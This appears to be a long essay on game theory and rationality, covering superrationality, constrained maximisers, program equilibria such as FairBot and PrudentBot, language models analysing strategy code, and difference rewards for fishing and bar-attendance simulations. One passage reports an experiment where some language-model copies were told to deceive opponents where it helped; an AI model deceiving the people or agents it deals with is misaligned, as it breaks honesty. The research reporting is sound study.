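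Hofstadter worried about "reverberant doubt", in which you waver slightly, realise that everyone else is probably wavering too, become more worried, realise that they are as well, and end up pushing the button. But if each of the other 19 people has a 5 per cent chance of pushing, refraining is still worth about $377 on average. Pushing becomes the better choice only when that chance is above about 11 per cent, so smaller doubts need not grow. The symmetry argument is also easier to accept in this game than in the swap, because everyone's refraining is a Nash equilibrium. Following the argument leads to the better of two equilibria, and nobody has to give up a best response.

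The worry in the swap is that some people don't accept the argument at all. Suppose that a fraction s of the population is superrational, that the rest always cheat, and that nobody can tell who is who. If the superrational players are honest, each earns 2s dollars on average, and if they all cheat, each earns $1. As a group, they therefore do better by being honest if s is above 1/2. But when they are honest, the people who always cheat earn 1 + 2s dollars on average, a dollar more than the honest players, whatever the value of s.

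If successful types spread, this one-dollar difference will drive out the honest players. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantian players have an advantage over Nash players if they can identify whom they are facing, and that natural selection otherwise favours the Nash players. In the swap, honest players who could recognise one another would earn $2 together and cheat everyone else. They would average 1 + s dollars, while the cheats would earn $1.

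Alger and Weibull found that partly Kantian preferences can survive without such recognition if people tend to meet others who share their preferences, for instance because they deal mostly with relatives or neighbours. For the swap, we can reuse the calculation that gave Lewis's threshold, with a as how often honest players meet other honest players and b as how often cheats meet other cheats. Honest players earn more than cheats when the average of a and b is above 0.75.

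## Players who can read each other's decision rules

Honest players do well in the swap if they can tell who would cheat them. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of rational choice on this ability in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximiser" always takes the act with the highest expected utility, and so sends an empty box. His "constrained maximiser" is honest with people who are disposed to be honest in return, and cheats everyone else. If dispositions are visible, two constrained maximisers get $2 each when they meet, while a straightforward maximiser gets $1 whichever type it meets. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises Gauthier as concluding that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

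Gauthier's argument also depends on the claim that an act is rational if it follows from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. Critics reject this claim because a constrained maximiser who is packing the box would still gain a dollar by leaving it empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when the player would gain by ignoring it.

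### Two outcomes that fit one rule

The philosopher Holly Smith objected that Gauthier's rule is circular. Suppose Ann and Bob are both constrained maximisers. Ann will be honest if Bob is disposed to be honest with her, but that depends on whether she is disposed to be honest with him. Both follow the rule if both are honest, because each is honest with an honest person, but they also follow it if both cheat, because each cheats a cheat. The rule doesn't determine which of these happens, just as nothing determines whether the Truth Teller is true or false.

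Other pairs of rules fit no outcome. If Ann's rule is to do whatever Bob does and Bob's is to do the opposite of Ann, no pair of acts follows both rules. Nigel Howard, who studied such rules systematically, avoided these problems by arranging the rules in levels, much as Russell did with statements. At the lowest level, both players choose to be honest or to cheat. One level up, Bob can choose a rule for responding to Ann's act, such as copying it. At the next level, Ann can choose a response to each of Bob's rules. The game then has an equilibrium in which both are honest, because Bob copies Ann and Ann is honest only if Bob's rule is to copy her. But Howard's levels don't determine which level the players should use or who should do the copying.

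The philosopher Peter Danielson changed the question from how to play the swap to how to design a player that does well against many others. His players are computer programs that can read and run one another. Gauthier's rule becomes "be honest if the other would be honest in response". Danielson prefers a stricter rule, which also requires that the other would cheat in response to cheating. Against someone who is always honest, a player using Gauthier's rule earns $2, while one using Danielson's earns $3 by cheating. A player that followed either rule literally might never reach a decision when it met a copy of itself, so Danielson wrote approximations that do reach one and are honest with their own copies.

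### Programs that recognise their copies

Tennenholtz formalized this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs and then determines that player's act. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

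In the swap, both players could submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, send the object. Otherwise, send an empty box." The program only compares the two texts, so it doesn't have to predict what the other program will predict. If both players submit it, both send the object and earn $2 each. A player who submits anything else instead receives an empty box and earns at most $1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit this program.

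Ann's program affects what Bob's does, because Bob's program reads it. Even causal reasoning therefore favours submitting the copy if Bob has submitted one, so this result doesn't rely on the symmetry argument. The result also answers the doubt about intentions, because a program that left the box empty at the last moment would have a different text, and Bob's program would have cheated in response.

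The program's weakness is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would cheat each other if one had an added comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two groups of programmers who had the same idea but wrote it differently would get $1 each whenever their programs met. A list of approved variants would help, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

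### Löb's theorem

A more flexible program would consider what the other program does instead of how its text reads. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot, which is honest if it can prove that the other program will be honest with it, and otherwise cheats. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act, and mutual honesty and mutual cheating again both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs.

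Let S be a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof) that includes the standard axioms for whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so S can express the statement "S proves P", written □P. By Löb's theorem, if S proves □P → P ("if S proves P, then P is true"), then S proves P.

This is surprising because □P → P looks like a harmless expression of trust in S, which ought to hold for every P. According to the theorem, S can prove it only for statements that S proves anyway. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

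1. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if S proves L, then P".
2. If S proves L, then S proves "if S proves L, then P". It also proves that it proves L, because a proof is something S can check. So S proves P.
3. We assumed that if S proves P, then P is true. So if S proves L, then P is true.
4. Step 3 has arrived at L itself, and all this reasoning is available within S, so S proves L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, S proves P.

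Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about the sentence "S proves this sentence". If H is that sentence, □H → H holds by definition, so S proves H by Löb's theorem. The Truth Teller, "This sentence is true", has no settled truth value, but replacing "true" with "provable in S" gives H, which is provable and, if S proves only truths, also true.

### Why two FairBots are honest

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot is honest with the second, and B the statement that the second is honest with the first. The argument has five lines:

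1. If S proves A, then B is true, and if S proves B, then A is true. (This is how the programs work.)
2. So if S proves both A and B, both are true.
3. If S proves "A and B", it proves each of them.
4. So if S proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".

Both programs find their proofs and both are honest. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The programs don't have to have the same source code or programming language, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different formal systems, within limits.

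The argument leads to honesty because FairBot needs a proof to be honest but not to cheat. Suppose instead that each program is honest unless it can prove that the other will cheat. If A and B now stand for the statements that the programs cheat, the same five lines prove that both cheat. Programs with this rule earn $1 each, compared with $2 each for FairBots, even though the rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's.

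A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a version that checks only proofs up to a length k and cheats if it finds none. An earlier result by Critch, Dennis and Russell shows that two of these programs are both honest if k is large enough. The proof can fit within this limit because it doesn't need to follow the endless chain of "it proves that I prove that it proves". Duclaux and colleagues put the theory of such programs into Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

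### FairBot against other programs

If the other program always cheats, no sound system can prove that it will be honest, so FairBot cheats too and gets $1. More generally, FairBot is never honest with a program that cheats it. If the other program is always honest, FairBot proves this and is honest in return, so it gets $2 when it could have gotten $3 by cheating.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw for a program to cooperate with one that always cooperates. They give the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it can be treated as a player that always cooperates. Even so, nobody feels obliged to return the favor by spreading the virus. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and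 would defect against a program that always defects.

The table shows what the program on the left earns in the swap against each program along the top.

| | Always cheats | Always honest | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | $1 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Always honest | $0 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| FairBot | $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $1 | $3 | $2 | $2 |

PrudentBot's second test needs a slightly stronger formal system than its first. FairBot cheats a constant cheat because there is no proof that the cheat is honest. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's second test uses a system that adds the first one's consistency as an axiom.

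The second test also has to involve a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this type acts only on what it can prove about how the other program behaves towards it, it can't be honest with FairBot and also cheat a program that is always honest. Both are provably honest with it, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

### Ending the regress by chance

Proving things about a program may be infeasible if the program is, for example, a large neural network. Running the other program to see what it does is easier, but two programs that do this to each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that, with a small probability ε, is honest without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would act towards it, and does the same.

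If ε is 0.1 and two of these programs meet, Ann's runs Bob's, which runs Ann's, and so on. Each run has a 10 per cent chance of being honest without running anything further, so the chain eventually ends, after 10 runs on average. The last run is honest and each earlier one copies the run after it, so all of them are honest and both players are certain to get $2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also begins honestly and then copies.

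As long as ε is below one half, Ann can't gain by submitting a different program. If her program is honest with probability q, Bob's is honest with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and she earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q dollars on average. This is highest when q is 1, when she earns $2. Unlike FairBot, though, Bob's program can lose a little to a cheat. With ε at 0.1, a program that always cheats earns $1.20 against it, while Bob's program earns only $0.90. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind and proof-based ones are also honest with each other, so players don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

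With three players, the chain of simulations can become a tree that keeps growing, because each program would run the two others with probability 0.9, starting 1.8 new runs on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fixed this by having each program first draw a random number of steps. If the number is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, but controls their random numbers so that each copy has fewer steps left. The programs in effect play a repeated game, and no copy can detect whether it is in a simulation.

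How much this achieves depends on whether the programs share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third one does. The threat of two lawyers should therefore deter a thief. It does when the programs share random numbers, because the other two programs simulate the same theft and both hire a lawyer.

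Without shared random numbers, the first pirate can submit a program that runs off with probability three quarters. Each of the other two pirates' programs detects a theft in its own simulations three quarters of the time, but these results may not match each other or what the first pirate actually does. Whether the other two respond with lawyers or by running off themselves, the first pirate averages at least 10.66 pieces, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation without shared random numbers can't produce every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can.

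### Language models as readers and writers

Until recently, programs were poor at analysing other people's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models analyse code much better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes with programs that randomise.

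Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's last program and revise its own. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs themselves read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they came to rely on simple rules like tit-for-tat. These experiments are weak evidence that readable code produces cooperation, because tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players see only each other's past moves.

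In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write a best response to another player's code, then improve it using payoffs and software test results. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which players gather food together. The players in those games mostly want the same thing, so these results don't show that the method would get two players to be honest in the swap.

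Glass used plain-language descriptions of strategies instead of code. In his game, one player has 60 units and, after seeing a description of the other's strategy, either shares them equally or keeps them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both descriptions and decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. One of the nine strategies, Mirror, shares only with those who would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and keeping both fit the description, as they do for two constrained maximisers. The model chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the model rather than to the descriptions.

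Mirror finished first and the strategy of always taking finished last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions. But under these payoffs, conditional sharing requires little sacrifice. In Glass's utilities, which grow more slowly as a player gets richer, the recipient gains about five times what the giver loses, whereas an honest player in the swap gives up $1 so that the other gains $2.

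### Too many equilibria

Players who can read each other's rules can sustain honesty, but they may still end up cheating. If Bob submits a program that always cheats, Ann can do no better than to cheat, so a pair of programs that always cheat is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing their acts independently, with or without randomising, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the swap, that payoff is $1.

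Suppose Ann is always honest and Bob is honest 60 per cent of the time. Ann averages $1.20 and Bob $2.40. Two programs that follow this arrangement with each other, and cheat any program with a different text, form an equilibrium. Ann would prefer the equilibrium where both get $2, but if Bob has already submitted his program, she does best to accept $1.20. The players need some criterion besides equilibrium to choose among the equilibria.

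No program does best against all opponents, because for any program X, someone could write another that is honest with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues found similar obstacles even among programs that respond only to provable behaviour. PrudentBot seems a sensible choice if the likely opponents are the ones in the table, but choosing it on that basis requires a judgement about which opponents are likely.

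With Glass's strategies, the result can depend on the starting population. When successful strategies spread quickly, two mixtures are stable. In one, strategies that punish indiscriminate sharing have eliminated the unconditional sharers. In the other, unconditional sharers survive because other strategies punish anyone who would take from them. About 80 per cent of randomly chosen starting mixtures led to the first. Everyone who remains in either population shares almost all the time, so their success doesn't show which norm is more rational.

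### Partly readable players

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only probabilities for what the other program might be. If these probabilities never depend on what the other player actually submitted, the game is the same as the ordinary swap, where cheating is the dominant strategy. In their computer experiments, making programs more transparent increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much emerged when successful programs spread.

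People can partly read each other's decision rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "translucent" and suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read because they often have to deliberate in public. Barasz and colleagues think that people's ability to read one another is very little like a reliable exchange of source code.

Gauthier allowed for this in his own argument. Suppose a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and are honest with probability p, and otherwise both cheat. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained maximiser has a probability q of mistaking the cheat for an honest person and losing the object. In the swap, constrained maximisers then average 1 + rp − (1 − r)q dollars, and straightforward maximisers average 1 + 2rq. Constrained maximisers do better if p/q is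 greater than 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they earn more than the cheats only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise one another (p) as to fall for a cheat (q). With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, they average $1.25 and the cheats $1.10. If q rises to 0.25, they average about $1.18 and the cheats $1.25. When only one person in ten is constrained, the ratio of p to q has to exceed 11, so the first few constrained maximisers in a population of cheats would need to be very good at telling one another from cheats.

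## Rewarding each agent for its effect on the group

Constrained maximisers do better than cheats only if they can recognise one another. A designer who can choose what each agent tries to maximise can avoid this problem by rewarding each agent for what it adds to the group's total. In the swap, the two players' total is $4 if both are honest, $3 if one cheats and $2 if both do, so sending the object adds $1 whatever the other player does. Under this reward, honesty would be the dominant choice, and neither player would need to predict the other or read their rule.

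Engineers developed this idea for large systems of learning machines that no central controller can direct individually, such as the routers in a communications network.

### Contribution and effect

In *Improving resource exploitation via Collective Intelligence*, Boschetti (2007) explains the idea with two apple pickers, Paul and Mary, who can each carry two bags. If the orchard yields two bags and they take one each, Paul has contributed one bag, but his effect on the total is zero, because Mary would have carried both bags without him. If the orchard yields four bags and they take two each, Paul's contribution and his effect on the total are both two bags.

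A difference reward pays an agent for its effect. If G is the group's result, the agent's difference reward is

D = G − G′,

where G′ is the result with that agent's own action removed and everyone else's actions unchanged. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. Computing G′ doesn't require working out how the others would have behaved without the agent, which is usually impossible. It only requires deleting one action from the record and calculating the result again.

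A system is factored if a change in a single agent's action raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the group's result. Difference rewards make a system factored because G′ doesn't depend on what the agent does, so a change that raises G by 3 also raises D by 3.

Paying the apple pickers by the bag isn't factored. If Mary is about to take both bags from the small orchard, Paul can gain one by going there too, but the total stays at two. The group's total is the sum of the pickers' bags, so any change that gave both of them more would also raise the total. Wolpert and colleagues warn that this property isn't enough, because a single agent can still gain at the others' expense.

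Factored rewards don't guarantee the best result either, because the definition covers changes by only one agent at a time. Suppose Ann and Bob produce 2 if both go right, 1 if both go left and 0 if they differ. If both are going left, neither can improve the group's result or their own difference reward by switching alone.

### Seven nights at the bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the difference reward on a version of the El Farol problem in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights every week. A night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group. This value peaks at 2.21 with six visitors, then falls to 0.44 with 24 and to almost zero with 100. Six visitors on every night would require only 42 agents, a quarter of the total.

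Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward it would get on each night. After a visit, it moves that night's estimate towards the reward it received. It picks nights at random but favours those with high estimates, more strongly as time goes on. The researchers compared three rewards: an equal share of the value of the night the agent attended, the total value of all seven nights, and the difference reward.

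Rewarding every agent with the group total also makes the system factored, but agents learn slowly from it. Suppose an agent joins five others and raises the value of that night by 0.034. If attendance on another night goes from six to ten in the same week, that change lowers the total by 0.32, which hides the agent's positive effect. The difference reward is still 0.034, because the other night's value appears in both G and G′ and cancels out. To compute it, an agent needs to know only how many came on its own night.

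The researchers define a reward's learnability as its sensitivity to the agent's own action divided by its sensitivity to the other agents' actions. They estimate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the group total in this problem.

Over 50 runs, agents rewarded with either the group total or difference rewards eventually reached the best result on average. Those rewarded with the group total took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as those with difference rewards. With equal shares, the group's result got worse as the agents learned. In a typical example at week 2,000, the group's reward was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the group total and 3.25 with equal shares.

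In the best outcome, six agents come on each of six nights and the other 132 crowd into the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. This works because a newcomer does the most harm on a night with about a dozen people, and less on one that is already much more crowded. Joining 12 others lowers a night's value by 0.13, joining 24 lowers it by 0.05, and joining 131 hardly changes it.

The 36 agents on the good nights each enjoy an evening worth 0.37, while the other 132 gain almost nothing. With equal shares, about 24 agents come each night, and each has an evening worth about 0.018. Most agents are therefore slightly worse off in the best of the three outcomes than in the worst. Any of the 132 could have an evening worth 0.31 by joining one of the groups of six. They don't, because a seventh visitor lowers the total value of the night by 0.027, and their reward measures only that effect.

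### When others copy the agent

The difference reward treats everyone else's actions as fixed, so it misjudges an agent's effect on the group if other agents react. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer studied leaders who each have two followers that must attend the bar on the same night as their leader. Removing only the leader's action leaves the followers at the bar without their leader, which could never happen. They chose payoffs that exploited this flaw, and leaders who maximised their difference rewards produced the worst possible result for the group.

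They fixed the problem by having the program put agents with correlated choices into sets of three. Each set then received one difference reward, calculated by removing all three actions together. After this change at week 500, the group's result quickly rose to its maximum. The program uses only correlation, so it would also treat psychological twins as a single unit, even though neither twin influences the other.

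### A fishing fleet

Boschetti applied difference rewards to simulated fishing boats that choose a zone in each period. The boats in a zone share its fish equally, up to a limit of five units each, and the fish recover fully before the next period. In a zone with 50 units, the tenth boat adds five to the fleet's catch and the eleventh adds nothing. When the eleventh arrives, each boat's own catch falls only from 5 to about 4.5, so the difference reward shows much more clearly that the zone is full.

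Each boat chose zones at random, favouring those that had given it the best results over the last 20 periods. The table shows average catches over ten runs.

| What guides each boat | Fleet's catch, 20 boats (maximum 100) | Fleet's catch, 50 boats (maximum 250) | Best and worst boat of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 99 | 247 | 4.96 and 4.91 |
| Its own catch | 96 | 237 | 4.92 and 4.53 |
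| An equal share of the fleet's catch | 95 | 213 | 4.27 and 4.27 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 91 | 207 | 4.23 and 4.07 |

The 50 boats could fish in four zones, one with 100 units of fish and three with 50 each. The ideal split is 20 boats in the rich zone and 10 in each of the others. Boats with difference rewards averaged 20.04 and 9.99, although nobody had told them where the fish were. When the larger stock moved to another zone after 220 periods, these boats recovered in fewer than 20 periods, while boats guided by their own catch had not fully recovered by the end of the run.

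Boschetti concludes that the common goal requires no individual sacrifice. That is true in this fishery, where even the worst boat with difference rewards did about as well as the best selfish one. But the fishery has exactly enough fish for every boat to fill up, while the bar had good places for only a quarter of the agents.

### When fish are scarce

In *An information-based adaptive strategy for resource exploitation in competitive scenarios*, Boschetti and Brede (2009) varied the supply of fish from half to twice what 50 boats could carry. Boats guided by the difference reward caught more when fish were plentiful, but boats guided by their own catch did better when fish were scarce. The advantage changed at a supply slightly below the fleet's capacity.

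The difference reward fails in a shortage because it can be zero for every boat. Suppose the 50 boats have 150 units of fish in one zone and 50 in the other, and 32 of them choose the richer zone. The fleet catches everything and would still do so if any one boat were absent, so every difference reward is zero. After enough periods like this, the boats have nothing to guide them and choose at random. The richer zone may then have fewer than the 30 boats it needs, and some of its fish go uncaught. Selfish boats still have a reason to prefer the richer zone, since each catches 4.7 units there and 2.8 in the other.

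Boschetti and Brede therefore let each boat keep both records and follow whichever pointed more clearly to a particular zone. This combined rule did as well as the better single-record rule in both shortage and plenty, and did better than either rule near the switch between those conditions.

The switching point also depends on the size of the problem. In *Managing renewable resources via Collective Intelligence*, Brede, Boschetti and McDonald (2007) found that 50 boats did better with the selfish rule when the supply was below about 0.8 of capacity. With 200 boats and 20 zones, the difference reward was better even when fish were scarce.

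In his paper on rationality, Boschetti uses this threshold to argue that rational behaviour depends on the situation. But the fishing studies measure both decision rules by the size of the catch, and that criterion stays the same when the best rule changes at the threshold.

### Two tragedies

In a commons, many people can use a resource and nobody can exclude anyone else. Each user gains by taking more, but together they may destroy the resource. Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. Overfishing is an example, and it does more harm if the fish don't recover fully. In an anticommons, many people can each exclude the others, so the resource may go unused. Biomedical research can suffer this way if it depends on patents with many different owners.

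*Commons and Anticommons in a simple Renewable Resource Harvest Model* (Brede and Boschetti, 2007) treats the two tragedies as opposite ends of a scale from no regulation to too much. In its model, 80 fishermen share a stock that regrows between harvests. With no restrictions, each takes 1.25 per cent of the stock, so together they take all of it and fishing ends.

A fisherman can pay to obstruct everyone else, for example by lobbying for a ban on equipment that only the others use. Each obstructor slightly reduces the others' fishing effort, but not their own. This can benefit the obstructor because it protects the stock and because a smaller total catch raises the price of fish. Over time, the fishermen adopt whichever strategy earns more.

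When obstruction costs 0.8, the outcome depends on how many fishermen obstruct at the start:

- With fewer than 20, there are too few fish for obstruction to pay, so people give it up and the stock collapses.
- With 20 to 55, the population settles into a stable mix of the two strategies, with about 33 obstructors according to the model's equations.
- With more than 55, obstruction spreads to everyone, which Brede and Boschetti call the anticommons.

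The mix is stable because when a few more people obstruct, catches grow and the price falls until obstruction no longer covers its cost. A policymaker can raise the group's income by changing that cost, but this also brings the mix closer to collapse. In one run with a cost of 1.1, the population stayed near the mix for a long time until a chance fluctuation destroyed the fishery.

Boschetti concludes that the group remains viable only if some members regulate the rest. The regulators catch more fish, and if the others insisted on the same right, nobody could fish at all. This is a problem for the symmetry argument, because players in identical positions have to behave differently. But the arrangement is less unfair than it sounds, because in the stable mix obstructors and non-obstructors earn the same once obstructors have paid for their lobbying.

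Boschetti's conclusion is also stronger than the numbers justify. In the runs described above, if all 80 fishermen obstructed, each would still fish at 37 per cent of full effort. With the prices from the paper's other example, their total income would be about 8,900, compared with about 5,800 in the stable mix. His description fits that other example, where obstruction is twice as strong and about 63 obstructors can stop all fishing.

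Regulation can also treat everyone equally. At the same prices, a central authority could give every fisherman a quota of 1.25 units, for a total income of 10,000. Some groups don't need regulation. *Harvesting the Commons* (2018) finds that if the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting, people use an unmanaged commons at the rate that is best for everyone.

### Who sets the goal

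A difference reward can serve any goal, so using one doesn't show that the goal is good. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, say that the group's goal comes from outside the system. For example, an economy has no goal of its own, but an observer can judge it by its gross domestic product.

In the bar example, the designers measured the group's success by adding up everyone's enjoyment. By that measure, 36 good evenings and 132 worthless ones are better than 168 poor ones. If they had chosen to maximise the enjoyment of the worst-off agent, the best result would have been an even spread of 24 agents a night, which is roughly what equal shares produced.

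Boschetti says his most important concern about the fishing model is its assumption that fish always recover fully, because if they don't, the largest possible catch may be the wrong goal. *Harvesting heterogeneous renewable resources* (Brede and de Vries, 2008) found that more cooperative strategies with long-term planning reduce the risk of overharvesting.

### Why an agent should accept it

Wolpert and Tumer point out that the designer of an artificial system controls the agents' entire "psychology". A government has less freedom, because people already have their own goals and laws can only add rewards and penalties. Someone in the swap who wants money still gains a dollar by cheating, even if a designer would prefer them to maximise something else. The difference reward replaces the swap with a different game, as a strong enough Kantian concern does, so it doesn't show that honesty is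 rational in the original swap.

Payments can sometimes give people a reason to play the new game. Suppose that enjoyment at the bar has a money value, and that the owner charges each visitor for the enjoyment their presence takes away from the others. On a night with six people, each would pay 0.33 and still be 0.03 better off. A seventh visitor would have to pay 0.34 for an evening worth 0.31, so they would stay away. If the owner divided the fees equally among all 168 people, each would receive about 0.07. Even those on the crowded night would then be better off than with an even spread, where everyone gets 0.018.

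This requires someone with the power to collect the fees and enough information to set them. Using the difference reward as a wage would be harder to defend. When the orchard yields two bags, Paul and Mary each have an effect of zero, so neither would be paid, although nobody would collect the apples if both stayed at home. In *Competitive scenarios, community responses and organizational implications*, Boschetti and Brede (2010) compare the method to rewarding employees for the benefit they demonstrably bring to a company. They acknowledge significant ethical concerns but don't discuss them.

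### A follower among selfish players

Agents who follow the difference reward are easy to exploit. Suppose a selfish agent at the bar leaves the crowded night and joins six followers on theirs. Each follower there now lowers the night's value by 0.027, so one of them moves to the crowded night, where it does almost no harm. In this way, 36 selfish agents can take every good place. The group's total is then as high as before, but all the followers are on the worthless night.

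Brede, Boschetti and McDonald (2006), in *Strategies for Resource Exploitation*, tested the four rules from the table in a mixed fleet of 50 boats, where rules that brought in larger catches spread. Unlike in the table, boats guided by a group catch shared only with one another. When the fish stayed in the same zones, boats following the difference reward took over most of the fleet. When part of the stock moved every 200 periods, selfish boats outnumbered them by about 30 to 15.

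The followers' share of the fleet was largest when the boats' total capacity roughly matched the supply of fish. As fish became scarcer, selfish boats drove the followers out. In an overcrowded fishery with 80 boats, followers gained an advantage just after the fish moved, because they adapted fastest, but lost it as the other boats caught up. When capacity was twice the supply, the remaining followers behaved almost at random, because they could rarely find a zone where their presence changed the catch.

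## Whether one criterion can serve for every case

The best decision rule for the fishing fleet depended on the supply of fish, and it also changes from one game to another. Boschetti concludes that no single criterion of rationality covers even very simple games.

### Boschetti's argument

Boschetti uses an undemanding definition, in which an agent is rational if it has a purpose and acts consistently with it. He thinks this definition requires players to be honest in the swap. They are in the same position, so each should expect the other to reach the same conclusion. A player who hopes to gain by cheating is assuming that the other has made a mistake or isn't rational.

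By the same reasoning, every player in the minority game would toss a coin, but Boschetti notes that players can do better by trying to outsmart one another. The reasoning works even less well in the fishery, where he thinks some members have to regulate the rest.

Boschetti attributes the difficulty of finding a common criterion to the feedback between a choice and the group. This feedback links the individual and group levels, so a problem that seems to concern only the agent concerns everyone. It also makes the question self-referential, and arguments go back and forth without end between the agents and between the two levels. The games leave out morality, emotion and social ties, which Boschetti thinks strengthens his case, because adding them could only make a common criterion harder to find.

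He sees three ways to define rational behaviour. The first is to fix a definition beforehand, on moral or ideological grounds. This is simple, but someone can always ask where the ideology came from, and the definition may lead to results like mutual cheating, which people then have to overcome by analysis and experience. The second is to study each problem and then devise a definition that works for it. This can avoid bad results, but it takes considerable work, and an agent may have to act before finishing it.

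Boschetti prefers to carry over a definition that has worked in similar problems and revise it when it fails. He doesn't mention a drawback of this approach, which is that an agent may not discover that two problems differ until it loses. In his own examples, the swap and the minority game look similar because in both the players have the same options and the same information, yet the rule "do what would be best if everyone did it" succeeds in the swap and fails in the minority game.

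### Four claims in one

"No single criterion" could mean any of the following:

- No criterion picks out one act in every game.
- Nobody can always work out what a criterion requires.
- No rule gives the best results in every game.
- No criterion always recommends its own adoption.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. The bandwagon election had two correct forecasts, and two constrained maximisers follow their rule whether both are honest or both cheat. The economist Robert Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, calls a theory determinate if a person's beliefs and desires always settle what the person should do, unless they are indifferent. He also explains why equilibrium can't make a theory determinate. If each player has exactly one rational strategy, those strategies must form a Nash equilibrium, because each player can foresee the other's choice and respond to it. But it doesn't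 follow that rational players must play a game's only equilibrium, unless we assume that every game has a determinate rational solution. Still, a criterion that permits several acts can rule out others, so the first claim shows only that a criterion may be incomplete.

The impossibility theorems about players who model one another support the claim about working out what to choose. They are a serious problem for a decision rule but a much smaller one for a criterion.

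### Four rules in three games

We can test whether one rule always gives the best results by comparing four rules in three games. The first game is the swap. The second is a three-player minority game, in which a player who is alone on a side wins 1 and the others get nothing. The third is a coordination game, in which two players who can't communicate each choose "high" or "low". They get 10 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ.

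Best responders do what is best for themselves, given a correct view of what the others are doing. Followers of the common pure choice take the act that would be best if everyone took it. Followers of the common mixed choice can also randomise, using the odds that would be best if everyone used them. With the difference reward, each player does whatever most raises the group's total, given the others' choices.

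The first three columns of results show the average payoff per player when everyone follows the rule. The last column shows a follower's payoff in the swap when the other player uses a different rule.

| Rule | Swap | Minority game | Coordination game | Lone follower in the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 1/4 or 1/3 | 10, 1 or 0.91 | 3 against any of the others |
| Common pure choice | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 against a best responder |
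| Common mixed choice | 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 0 against a best responder |
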